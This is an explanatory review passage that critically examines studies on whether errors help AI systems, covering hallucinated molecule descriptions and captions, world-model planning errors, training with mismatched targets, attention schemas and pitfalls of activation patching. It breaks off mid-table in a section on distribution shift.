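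Ranka and Chopra then tested whether the signal reached the output. They took a version of each image without the surroundings that cause the illusion, and replaced its activations in one layer with those from the illusion image. If the illusion carried over to the output, the brightness of the two patches should have shifted apart. In the church model, the shift was about 0.4% of a complete transfer, with a 95% interval from −0.1% to 1.4%. Three other models also showed no measurable shift. Ranka and Chopra call these signals "perceptual phantoms" because they are active inside the network but invisible in its output.

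A control experiment weakens this conclusion. Injecting an ordinary difference in brightness should have changed the pixels if the method worked, but it had no measurable effect. Because this control failed with a single denoising step, the absence of the illusion in the single-step tests is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A 20-step version found no shift either, but the injected activations were very unlike those the model normally produced for the plain image, so later layers may have filtered them out.

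Switching off channels while the model reconstructs the illusion image avoids this mismatch. Switching off the 140 channels this way barely changed the difference in brightness between the patches, and some random sets of channels had as much effect. But switching off the 140 changed the whole reconstructed image 18–21% more than switching off random channels did, so the output depends on these channels in some way.

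The illusion signal itself may still be unused, at least in these conditions. The images had only a little added noise, so the colours of the patches were fairly easy to recover. If illusions are best guesses, a patch's surroundings should matter most when the image is hard to make out.

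## Do false statements help language models solve problems?

A language model's errors often appear in the text it produces, unlike the illusion signals in image models, which are hidden in their activations. Researchers call plausible but false text a hallucination, though they disagree about the definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define it as a wrong answer given with no expression of doubt. Only 35% of the 91 hallucination papers they examined used a definition of this kind. An older definition covers both text that contradicts a source and text that adds something that can't be confirmed from the source, even if the addition is true.

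A false statement can be a model's final answer or a step towards it. If a model wrongly answers whether a drug is toxic, the error has no benefit. But if the model first writes a description that falsely says the drug contains chlorine, then uses that description as input, its final answer may still be right. Correcting the description and having the model answer again could show whether the false statement helped.

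### False descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, gave seven language models yes-or-no questions about molecules from five datasets. The questions were whether a molecule blocks HIV, enters the brain from the blood (BBBP), failed clinical trials because of toxicity (ClinTox), has side effects on the reproductive system or breast (SIDER), or may harm mitochondria (Tox21). Each prompt contained the molecule's SMILES string, a line of characters that encodes its atoms and bonds. The researchers added one of four things to it:

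- nothing
- a caption from MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules
- facts from the chemical database PubChem, such as the molecule's name, formula and weight
- a description written by one of the seven language models

They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model rates a random "yes" molecule as more likely to be a yes than a random "no" molecule. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. These are the averages over the five datasets, with GPT-4o's descriptions representing the fourth kind of text:

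| Model | String only | MolT5 | PubChem | GPT-4o's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 54.7 | 60.7 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 46.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 53.1 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

The main evidence that hallucinations help comes from Falcon3-Mamba. It scored 9.6 points higher with GPT-4o's descriptions than with the string alone, and 8.2 points higher than with PubChem's facts. The other six models scored higher with PubChem's facts than with descriptions from any of the seven language models. However, PubChem has an advantage besides accuracy, because a model that sees a drug's name may use what it learned about the drug in training. PubChem covers only 88% of the molecules.

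Much of Falcon3-Mamba's gain came from moving from below chance to slightly above it. A score below 50 means the model tends to rank molecules the wrong way round, which still takes some information about them. On ClinTox, Falcon3-Mamba scored 24.55 with PubChem's facts. Reversing its ranking would have given 75.45, far more than the 53.55 it scored with GPT-4o's text. Over the five datasets, its scores were on average 8.9 points from chance with PubChem's facts, 6.9 with the string alone and 3.7 with GPT-4o's text. Some of that distance may be luck, and a user would need other labelled molecules to know when to reverse a ranking. But GPT-4o's text seems to have helped more by removing a misleading signal than by adding useful information.

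ClinTox also accounts for about 70% of the gain over PubChem. Without it, the average gain falls from 8.2 points to 3.0. The ClinTox test set has 148 molecules, only 11 of them positive, so a score near chance has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

Another result suggests that scores vary a lot between runs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6 with descriptions it had written at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.6. In a separate experiment, it scored 57.0 with descriptions written at 0.5 and 56.1 with descriptions written at 0.7. A temperature of 0.6 is unlikely to be about ten points worse than both 0.5 and 0.7.

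Yuan and colleagues also looked for "beneficial hallucinations", descriptions that led Falcon3-Mamba to a correct answer with more confidence than any of the other three inputs did. Another language model classified 85% of these as errors about the molecule's structure. That figure means little unless we know how common such errors were in descriptions that didn't help.

The share of beneficial descriptions closely follows the share of molecules for which the right answer is "no". With descriptions by Llama-3, for example:

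| Dataset | Right answer is "no" | Beneficial descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 96% | 84% |
| ClinTox | 93% | 82% |
| Tox21 | 86% | 77% |
| SIDER | 48% | 45% |
| BBBP | 16% | 18% |

The most likely explanation is that the added text made Falcon3-Mamba answer "no" more often, whatever the molecule was. This would produce many confident correct answers in datasets where most answers are "no", even if the content of the descriptions had no effect on them.

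It isn't clear how false the descriptions were. An automatic checker rated GPT-4o's descriptions as only 7.9% consistent with MolT5's captions, but those captions can also be wrong, so a low rating doesn't show which description is false. For example, Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, found that MolT5 wrongly described acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, as a ketone and a methyl ester.

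### Isolating the falsehood

GPT-4o's descriptions differ from the other inputs in length and vocabulary as well as accuracy, and they may contain true statements that help. The most direct control would correct only the false claims. A second would swap descriptions between molecules, which keeps the style and typical length but removes any information about the molecule being tested. A third would delete the false claims and keep the true ones.

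Software could do part of this work. Cook and Masala's system extracts claims such as "contains a hydroxyl group" from a description and checks them against the molecule's structure. It recognises 21 such groups of atoms, as well as ring sizes and properties such as weight.

A fourth control would reword the question without adding a description. Kim and colleagues found that rewording a question corrects some wrong answers. They call these errors "semantic illusions", and those that persist through every rewording and change of settings "confabulations". If Falcon3-Mamba's errors are often semantic illusions, almost any change to the prompt might correct some of them.

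### Faithful and hallucinated captions

*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a better-matched comparison. A model writes several captions for the same input, using the same prompt and settings. Automatic detectors then vote on whether each caption is faithful or hallucinated. Finally, a model answers a question about the original input with the help of either a faithful caption or a hallucinated one.

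On five text tasks, hallucinated captions gave higher accuracy than faithful ones in 20 of 35 comparisons and lower accuracy in 15, but on average accuracy was 0.5 points lower. On the task that used the same blood-brain barrier data as Yuan and colleagues, accuracy fell by 13.8 points for o3 and 11.7 points for DeepSeek-R1, which are both trained to reason at length before answering.

On image tasks, hallucinated captions did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gains ranged from 8 to 17 points in recognising plant diseases and from 0.7 to 17 points in diagnosing skin lesions. When the researchers replaced the detectors with a random choice, the difference shrank to at most 1.2 points and was not statistically significant. The detectors were therefore selecting captions by some property that affected performance, but that property may not have been falsehood.

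He and colleagues count speculative content that the image cannot confirm as hallucinated. A caption that correctly guesses the disease from a blurred leaf could count as a hallucination even though it gives the model the right answer. In their own example, a faithful caption listed a skin lesion's irregular borders, and the model wrongly called the lesion malignant. The model correctly called it benign when given a hallucinated caption that mentioned blood vessels suggesting a harmless growth.

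The researchers also masked the hallucinated words in cases where only the hallucinated caption had led to a correct answer. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 38% for skin lesions and 70% for plant diseases. The model evidently relied on those words, although some of the fall is expected because the cases were chosen for their correct answers. Masking also removes a correct guess along with any false detail, so the test doesn't show which of the two helped.

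The gains also depend on the temperature setting. For GPT-4o on skin lesions, hallucinated captions scored 11.8 points higher at a temperature of 0.6 but 5.1 points lower at 0.3. The main results use 0.6, which gave the largest gains of the four temperatures tested. The models tested, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones. Newer models may not benefit, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had losses on the molecule data.

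### Hallucination and creativity

False statements could also be a by-product of the loose associations that lead to new ideas. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) try to separate good hallucinations from bad ones with a test called HIC-Bench. It has 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields, such as designing a transport system that uses quantum levitation. Six language models answered each task ten times, in at most 70 tokens (roughly 50 words). Two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

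An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. The rule doesn't require a false statement, so it also identifies promising ideas that contain no errors. "Defective hallucinations" include irrelevant answers as well as false ones, and both published examples are off-topic rather than false.

When the prompt demanded feasibility and logical rigour, 9.6% of GPT-4o's answers were intelligent hallucinations and 1.3% were defective. Without those demands, 18.6% were intelligent hallucinations and 0.5% were defective. The rates changed in the same directions for the other five models, reaching 71.1% and 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Giving the models reference material reduced both rates in all six. The rate of intelligent hallucinations therefore doesn't have to rise and fall with the rate of defective answers.

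Yang and colleagues combine the two rates in an overall score,

$$0.6\,I + 0.4\,(1 - D - I),$$

where $I$ is the share of intelligent hallucinations and $D$ the share of defective ones. A model whose answers are all unremarkable scores 40%, which helps explain why every model except DeepSeek-R1 scored between 37% and 45%.

The ratings rely on judge models that were also among the models being compared. People checked 600 answers in one field, artificial intelligence, and agreed with 85.4% of the judges' "intelligent" labels and 95.7% of their "defective" ones. This makes the labels more credible in that field, but nobody built or tested the ideas.

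Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, instead applied three methods designed to reduce hallucination. In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, generates and answers questions to check it, and then revises it. DoLa subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer from those of the last layer, to favour information added by the later layers. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

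They tested five models on 199 programming problems and three of these models on story writing. For programs, "divergent creativity" was the share of techniques in a solution that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For stories, it measured how rarely short sequences of words were repeated. The results are changes relative to the same model without the method:

| Method | Programs | Stories |
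|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | mostly up, by as much as 12.5% | up 2–8% |
| DoLa | mostly down, by up to 2.5% | down 2–8% |
| Retrieval | between −5% and +3% | not tested |

Convergent creativity, which for programs means solving the problem within the given constraints, hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa suppresses early layers that contribute to novelty. Divergent creativity rose in some models when they strengthened the layers whose activations best predicted novel programs and weakened the layers that predicted them worst.

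These results count against a simple trade-off, but they are weak evidence about falsehood because the researchers did not measure how much each method reduced hallucination in these tasks. Their measures of novelty are also easy to satisfy. A program that uses four techniques, one of them absent from the human solutions, scores 25% even if it crashes. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, identified the techniques.

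False statements in fiction don't mislead readers, because readers don't take fiction as fact. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) trained a model to write surreal text, and some of their ten test users said it gave them new ideas.

### Generating and checking

Wrong answers do little harm when a system can generate many candidates and a reliable check discards the bad ones. A programmer can run a proposed program on test cases, and a laboratory can make a proposed protein and measure whether it is stable. Yang and colleagues cite "hallucinated" proteins, which neural networks designed without a natural counterpart, and some of which proved stable and functional in experiments. But a design is a proposal rather than a claim, so being new doesn't make it false.

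Suppose a cautious model solves 60% of problems and gives the same answer however often it tries. A bolder model is right only 5% of the time, but its attempts are independent. After $n$ attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n.$$

With one attempt, the cautious model does far better than the bold one. The bold model catches up at 18 attempts, and with 100 it finds a correct answer 99.4% of the time. Its advantage comes from the variety among its attempts. The wrong answers contribute nothing, and replacing any of them with a correct one would never make the result worse.

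The check has to be very reliable when good candidates are rare. If 1% of candidates are good and the check accepts all of them plus 5% of the bad ones, only about 17% of the accepted candidates are good. If it accepts only one in 10,000 of the bad ones, about 99% of the accepted candidates are good. As with flawed reward models, a flawed check does more damage if the system keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

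Checks also cost money. At a success rate of 5%, finding one good candidate takes 20 checks on average. That is trivial for a program that runs in a second but expensive for a protein that takes weeks to make, so a model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful in the second case.

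## How can one tell whether the error causes the good performance?

Falcon3-Mamba ranked molecules better when given false descriptions of them, but nobody tested whether correcting the descriptions would make its rankings worse. This repair test is the first of four that help show whether an error causes good performance. The fishmonger's forecast is a convenient example because we can calculate every cost exactly.

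### Four tests

If the fishmonger keeps ordering whatever amount the program prints, correcting the forecast from 8.72 kilograms to 10 raises his average daily cost from €1.755 to €3.99, so the bias is useful by the repair test.

The next step is to vary the size of the error from zero to double:

| Size of the bias | Forecast | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 kg | €3.99 |
| Half | 9.36 kg | €2.22 |
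| Actual size | 8.72 kg | €1.755 |
| One and a half times | 8.08 kg | €2.03 |
| Double | 7.44 kg | €2.58 |

The cost is lowest at the bias's actual size, as we would expect if someone had tuned the bias to the costs. If the cost were lowest at zero, the bias would be harmful, and if the cost were the same at every size, the bias would be idle. Varying the size can also show that a useful bias is too large, which the repair test cannot. If the program subtracted 2.56 kilograms, removing the whole bias would raise the daily cost from €2.58 to €3.99, so the bias would count as useful, even though halving it would save €0.82 a day.

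Researchers should then compare the distortion with equally large errors of other kinds. A forecast that is always 1.28 kilograms too high costs €12.01 a day, and one that is 1.28 kilograms too high or too low at random costs €6.88. Both have the same root-mean-square error as the low forecast, about 1.6 kilograms, but only the low forecast costs less than the unbiased one. The benefit therefore depends on the direction of the error and does not come from disturbing the system in general.

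The last test is to correct the error and refit whatever depends on it. Once the fishmonger subtracts the margin himself, his cost returns to €1.755, so the margin doesn't have to be in the forecast. In a learned system, refitting usually means more training, which can improve performance by itself, so the uncorrected system should get the same amount of extra training.

| Corrected in place | Corrected and refitted | Likely meaning |
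|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The error was harmful |
| Same | Same | The error was idle |
| Worse | Same as before | Other parts relied on the error but can do without it |
| Worse | Better than before | Other parts relied on the error, but it held the system back |
| Worse | Still worse | Other parts cannot make full use of the truth, or the error carried information |

The last row needs further tests. Wu and colleagues give an example where a classifier could draw the right boundary after a correction, but fails to find it because it has only six training examples. More data would solve that problem. If the boundary were too complex for the classifier to draw, a more flexible classifier would help. If neither change helps, the old error probably carried information. In another of their examples, an improved model makes the same predictions as a second model in the system, so the two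 together provide less information than before.

### Errors that all plans share

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses partial repairs to find which errors in a world model affect a planner's choices. The models turn a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how a sequence of actions will change it. The planner scores each candidate sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final state and the latent state of a goal image, so lower scores are better.

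Suppose the planner compares $K$ sequences from the same starting point. Let $z_j$ be the latent state that sequence $j$ really leads to, $p_j$ the predicted one, $e_j = p_j - z_j$ the error, and $\bar e$ the average error over all the sequences. Writing each error as $\bar e + (e_j - \bar e)$ and averaging the squares gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert e_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar e\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert e_j - \bar e\rVert^2 + \frac{2}{K}\,\bar e \cdot \sum_j (e_j - \bar e).$$

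The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The total error therefore splits exactly into a part that all candidate sequences share and a part that differs between them.

A shared error sounds harmless, since it moves every prediction by the same amount, but its effect depends on its direction. Suppose three sequences really lead to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the goal is (2, 0), so the third is best. If the model adds 5 to every second coordinate, the scores are 29, 26 and 25, and the planner still picks the third. If it adds 5 to every first coordinate, the scores are 9, 16 and 25, and the planner picks the first. The shared error is 25 in both cases. In general, it changes the gap between the scores of sequences $i$ and $j$ by

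$$2\,\bar e \cdot (p_i - p_j),$$

which is zero if the shared error is perpendicular to the difference between the two predictions.

Min and colleagues compared two repairs. The first removed the shared error, and the second kept it but replaced the predicted differences between sequences with the true ones. They tested four kinds of world model on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and moving a cube. Each task had 256 starting points, with 300 candidate sequences per starting point. They measured how well the scores ranked the sequences by their true distance from the goal, and how close to the goal the 30 best-scoring sequences actually ended.

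The shared error was larger than the differences in 14 of the 16 model-task pairs. In six of those 14, correcting the differences left more total error than removing the shared error did, yet gave better results on both measures. Removing the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any pair.

An earlier sample of 64 starting points per task gives an extreme example, the model DINO-WM on the arm task:

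| Predictions | Error removed | Rank correlation with real distance | Average real distance of the best-scoring 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 0.633 | 1.265 |
| Shared error removed | 92.4% | 0.635 | 1.406 |
| Differences corrected | 7.6% | 0.836 | 0.906 |
| Both corrected | 100% | 0.700 | 1.406 |

Perfect predictions did worse here than predictions that kept the shared error. On average, they also did worse for seven of the 16 pairs in this sample (three of the four models on the arm task and all four on the cube task). In a model that already had the differences right, the shared error would therefore count as useful under the repair test. Min and colleagues did not test whether this gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the likely cause is the planner's score, which relies on distance between latent states, an imperfect guide to physical distance. On the cube task,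 the score was almost unrelated to physical distance even with perfect predictions. An error can compensate for a bad score, in which case a better score would make the error unnecessary.

Correcting the differences also requires more information about the future than removing the shared error, because it uses the true outcome of each of the 300 sequences rather than only the average outcome. The comparison therefore shows which error affects the choice more, but not which is easier to fix.

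Min and colleagues also separated the pattern of the differences from their overall size. Predictions given the right pattern at the wrong size worked better than predictions given the right size with the wrong pattern. This was true on both measures in all 12 pairs outside the cube task.

Ordinary training can make the size worse. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences divided by the size of the true ones, and let $c$ measure how well their directions agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. The squared error in the differences, relative to their true size, is

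$$1 + g^2 - 2gc = (1-c^2) + (g-c)^2.$$

For a given positive $c$, this is smallest when $g = c$. A model that often gets the direction wrong can therefore reduce its error by understating how much the choice of action matters. The same shrinkage improved the noisy instrument's readings. On the block-pushing task, further training on squared error cut $g$ from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 steps ahead, with no clear change in $c$. In a follow-up with 2,048 new starting points, the quality of choices did not clearly differ between training methods that shrank the differences and methods that did not.

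The opposite repair did better in a separate experiment with a fifth model, LeWorldModel, in which the researchers averaged the actions of the 30 best-scoring sequences and carried out the result. Removing the shared error worked better than correcting the differences on the block and arm tasks, and neither repair was clearly better on the other two. This experiment differed from the main one in its model, starting points and measure of success, and the researchers could not tell which of these changed the result. They also found that the shared error was no closer to perpendicular in the six pairs where correcting the differences had worked better.

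No real planner could use either repair, because both require the true outcomes of actions it has not tried. Min and colleagues therefore looked for training methods that would reduce the error in the differences, and tested some of the resulting models in complete planning runs. On the arm task, one method reduced this error by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). None of the new methods clearly beat ordinary further training on any task.

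### Training on the wrong answers

A system can also improve during training for reasons unrelated to what the training was meant to teach. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models become better agents by learning to predict the results of actions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. During training, the model read a situation and an action, predicted the next observation, and earned a reward if its prediction was close enough to a target.

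In one version, the target was the true next observation. In another, it was a real observation from an unrelated moment. In a third, a coin toss decided the reward. The researchers kept the other training settings the same. Afterwards, the models attempted each household task 64 times, choosing from a list of available actions:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
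|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Mismatched targets made the predictions much worse than the untrained model's, but still produced 89% of the gain in single-attempt success that true targets produced. Random rewards produced 73% of that gain. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on accurate predictions.

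Training also changed the models' behaviour in other ways. The untrained model failed to produce a working action in 63% of steps, compared with 14–20% for the three trained models. It spent 25% of its steps repeating earlier cycles of action and observation, compared with 2–3%. The trained models also weighed alternative actions more often. These changes could explain much of the gain, although it is unclear how random rewards caused them.

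The order changed when the models had to compose their own actions instead of choosing from a list. Without training, single-attempt success was 0.02%, and the models solved 1.1% of the tasks within 64 attempts. These figures rose to 9.0% and 52.9% with true targets, 14.5% and 70.8% with mismatched targets, and 14.3% and 74.1% with random rewards. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments with no action list, the model trained on true targets solved 23 of 200 tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 29 for mismatched targets and 32 for random rewards. The model trained on true targets still had the highest single-attempt success there, but it was only 1.7%.

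The random-reward model is evidence against reading this as a sign that false predictions help an agent that has to compose its own actions. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those of the model trained on true targets, but it performed about as well as the model trained on mismatched ones. A second training method, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the target, did not produce the same reversal. Without the list, single-attempt success was 4.8% with true targets and 4.9% with mismatched ones, and the model trained on true targets solved more tasks within 64 attempts. The published intervals cover only variation between tasks, so the models might rank differently in another training run.

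Che and colleagues changed how the models learned but did not alter the predictions that a trained agent acted on. A repair test would take the agent trained on mismatched targets, replace its false predictions with true ones just before it acts, and measure its success again. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the false predictions help the agent, harm it or have no effect.

Some of the evidence suggests that the errors did not contribute to the good performance. In one episode, the agent trained on mismatched targets was holding an apple in front of a microwave. It predicted that heating the apple there would not work, tried it anyway and succeeded. The researchers also compared the models at 710 fixed decision points. The model trained on true targets favoured the real next observation over a false one more strongly than the model trained on mismatched targets did, typically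 by a factor of about 10,000, but after reasoning the two models chose similar actions.

In another control, the researchers scored groups of eight predictions as before, then shuffled the scores within each group. With the list, shuffling cut single-attempt success from 37.3% to 28.4% for true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% for mismatched ones. So rewarding a match helped even when the target was wrong, perhaps because the model can learn something about ALFWorld's objects and wording from any of its observations. With mismatched targets, shuffling also raised prediction accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6%, so better predictions again went with worse performance. But shuffling also changed everything else the model learned from those rewards.

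Accurate prediction may matter more in other tasks. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube experiment in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training.

### Simplified models of attention

Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano helped develop, holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention. The simplification could be a useful distortion if it itself improves control. But most experiments compare agents that have such a model with agents that have none, so they don't test whether a more accurate model would work better or worse.

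*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing accuracy. Its agent must follow a falling ball and catch it with a paddle. At each step, random noise turns about half the pixels black, except inside a small attention window that the agent can move. The agent has no memory, so it can lose track of the window. It also sees a second grid containing a black square, which starts at the window's position and can be moved freely by the agent. An earlier experiment by Wilterson and Graziano had forced such a square to copy the window exactly.

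| Agent | Reward for tracking (maximum 4) | Reward for catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to move the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Trained with a square that copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Learned, then the square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Learned, then the square disappears | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to use the square as a rough marker of its window, but the two were often in different columns. A separate network could locate the window 60% of the time from the noisy image alone, 61% from the square alone and 81% from both. The square therefore only had to supplement the image. It mattered most at intermediate noise levels and made little difference when the image had no noise or was all noise.

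The agent with the rough marker did as well as the one with the exact copy, so the inaccuracy seems to have made no difference. However, the agent with the exact copy was a separate agent that had trained with it from the start, so this comparison shows performance after refitting. Nobody gave an exact copy to the agent that had learned to use its own marker. That agent might have done worse with one, as the car did when its brakes received accurate distances. The marker's position may not be an error if the agent reads it by some rule other than "the window is here". To test how much the marker's accuracy matters, one could shift the square by one, two or three columns in a trained agent and compare the results with those of random shifts of the same size.

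*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) examines whether an attention schema helps networks understand each other. The study used image classifiers, some of which were also trained to predict their own attention, which gave them a schema. One network then judged whether a record of another's attention was real or scrambled. It was right 80.9% of the time if both networks had a schema, 70.6% if only the observed network did, 54.6% if only the judge did, and 52.8% if neither did. In a second task, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without one.

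Networks with a schema were no better at classifying images or at learning a second classification task, so the benefit did not come from greater general ability. But the schema networks also had a component that switched off some of their attention, which may have made their attention easier to tell from a scrambled version, regardless of how well the networks predicted it. Farrell and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the predictions.

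*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta et al., 2023) compares five ways of connecting attention to an internal model of it, called an attention schema, in games where agents avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. In preliminary results, the arrangement closest to attention schema theory had a marginal advantage. In another of the best variants, the agent acted on the schema's prediction of attention's output instead of the actual output. Using an estimate therefore did no obvious harm, but the researchers trained each variant separately and did not report how accurate the estimates were.

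### Pitfalls of patching

When a distortion is inside a neural network, a repair test usually requires activation patching, the method that produced the mixed results on magnitudes and illusions. Patching can make an error look useful when it has no effect on performance, or hide the effect of one that helps.

Intervening on a network risks creating activations it would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They found that three common intervention methods produce such activations. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but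 otherwise it can change the network's behaviour in misleading ways.

If performance drops after a repair, the cause may be the unnatural activations the repair produces rather than the loss of a useful error. A good control is an equally large and unusual change that leaves the error in place. Grant and colleagues also added a training penalty to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty did this without making the intervention less effective.

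Patching can also produce the expected result through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The network's three internal units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

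Suppose the input is 3, so the units hold (3, 0, 3), and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Patching only the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. But patching only along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (4, 1, 3), and the output is again 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This patch uses a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is normally silent. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction normally carries the signal.

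Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, which had to name the recipient in sentences about two people. If Mary and John are in a shop and John gives away some milk, the right answer is "Mary". Patching a learned direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. At another location, where they had independent evidence that the model used the direction, removing the same kind of part made little difference (140.7% against 127.5%).

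Other researchers dispute this interpretation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit example, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 2, and patching the third unit raises it by 2. The total of 2 matches the effect of patching the whole state. One can therefore describe (1, 1, 0) as a hidden pathway or as one of two real contributions that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this small network, but think cancelling pairs are unlikely to explain what they found in real models.

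A large effect from changing one part of a network does not prove that the network relies on that part. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, patching a learned direction just before the output moved a language model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The training procedure had searched for a direction with a large effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place.

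Incomplete removal creates the opposite problem, because a network may store the same distorted value in several places. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two words of a film review carry its sentiment. Patching either word alone in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive backup components may also take over when a patch changes the main one. If performance stays the same after a repair, the error may not affect performance, or the network may still be using another copy of it. Training a new probe on the later layers can show whether the distorted value is still there.

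## When does a distortion that helped begin to harm?

The fishmonger's low forecast can start to lose him money if his costs change. Suppose his supplier starts buying back unsold fish at €8 a kilogram, and his customers start charging him €8 for each kilogram he fails to deliver. A leftover kilogram now costs him €1 and a missing one €9, the same as for the caterer. He will therefore lose the same amount as the caterer, an average of €12.01 a day with the low forecast of 8.72 kilograms and €3.99 with the unbiased one.

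The bias stops saving money while leftover fish is still more than twice as expensive as missing fish. The low forecast leaves an average surplus of 0.047 kilograms and an average shortage of 1.329 kilograms a day. If a missing kilogram costs $a$ euros and a leftover kilogram costs $10-a$, the average daily cost is $0.047(10-a) + 1.329a$. This exceeds the €3.99 a day of the unbiased forecast once $a$ is above about €2.75, when a leftover kilogram costs about €7.25.

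A distortion that helped can become harmful when a system faces new costs, meets new situations, receives new goals, or comes under stronger optimisation, meaning a more intensive search for the highest-scoring option. A repair test run under the old conditions cannot detect the effects of these changes, so researchers have to repeat it under the new conditions.

### New situations

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a badly flawed model can look excellent until one occurs. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consists of an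 origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest".

A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations, and almost every turn it predicted was legal. But legal turns are weak evidence that the network had learned a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

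They therefore propose two measures that cover several upcoming turns. The first, compression, uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. They have the network continue the first route 30 times, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%. They then check whether it also gives each of those turns more than 1% after the second route. A single turn below the threshold counts as a failure.

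The other measure, distinction, compares two routes that lead to different places or have different destinations, so some continuations are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

To test the networks in new situations, the researchers added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The last four columns show the share of routes that were valid at different detour rates:

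| Training routes | Compression | Precision | Recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
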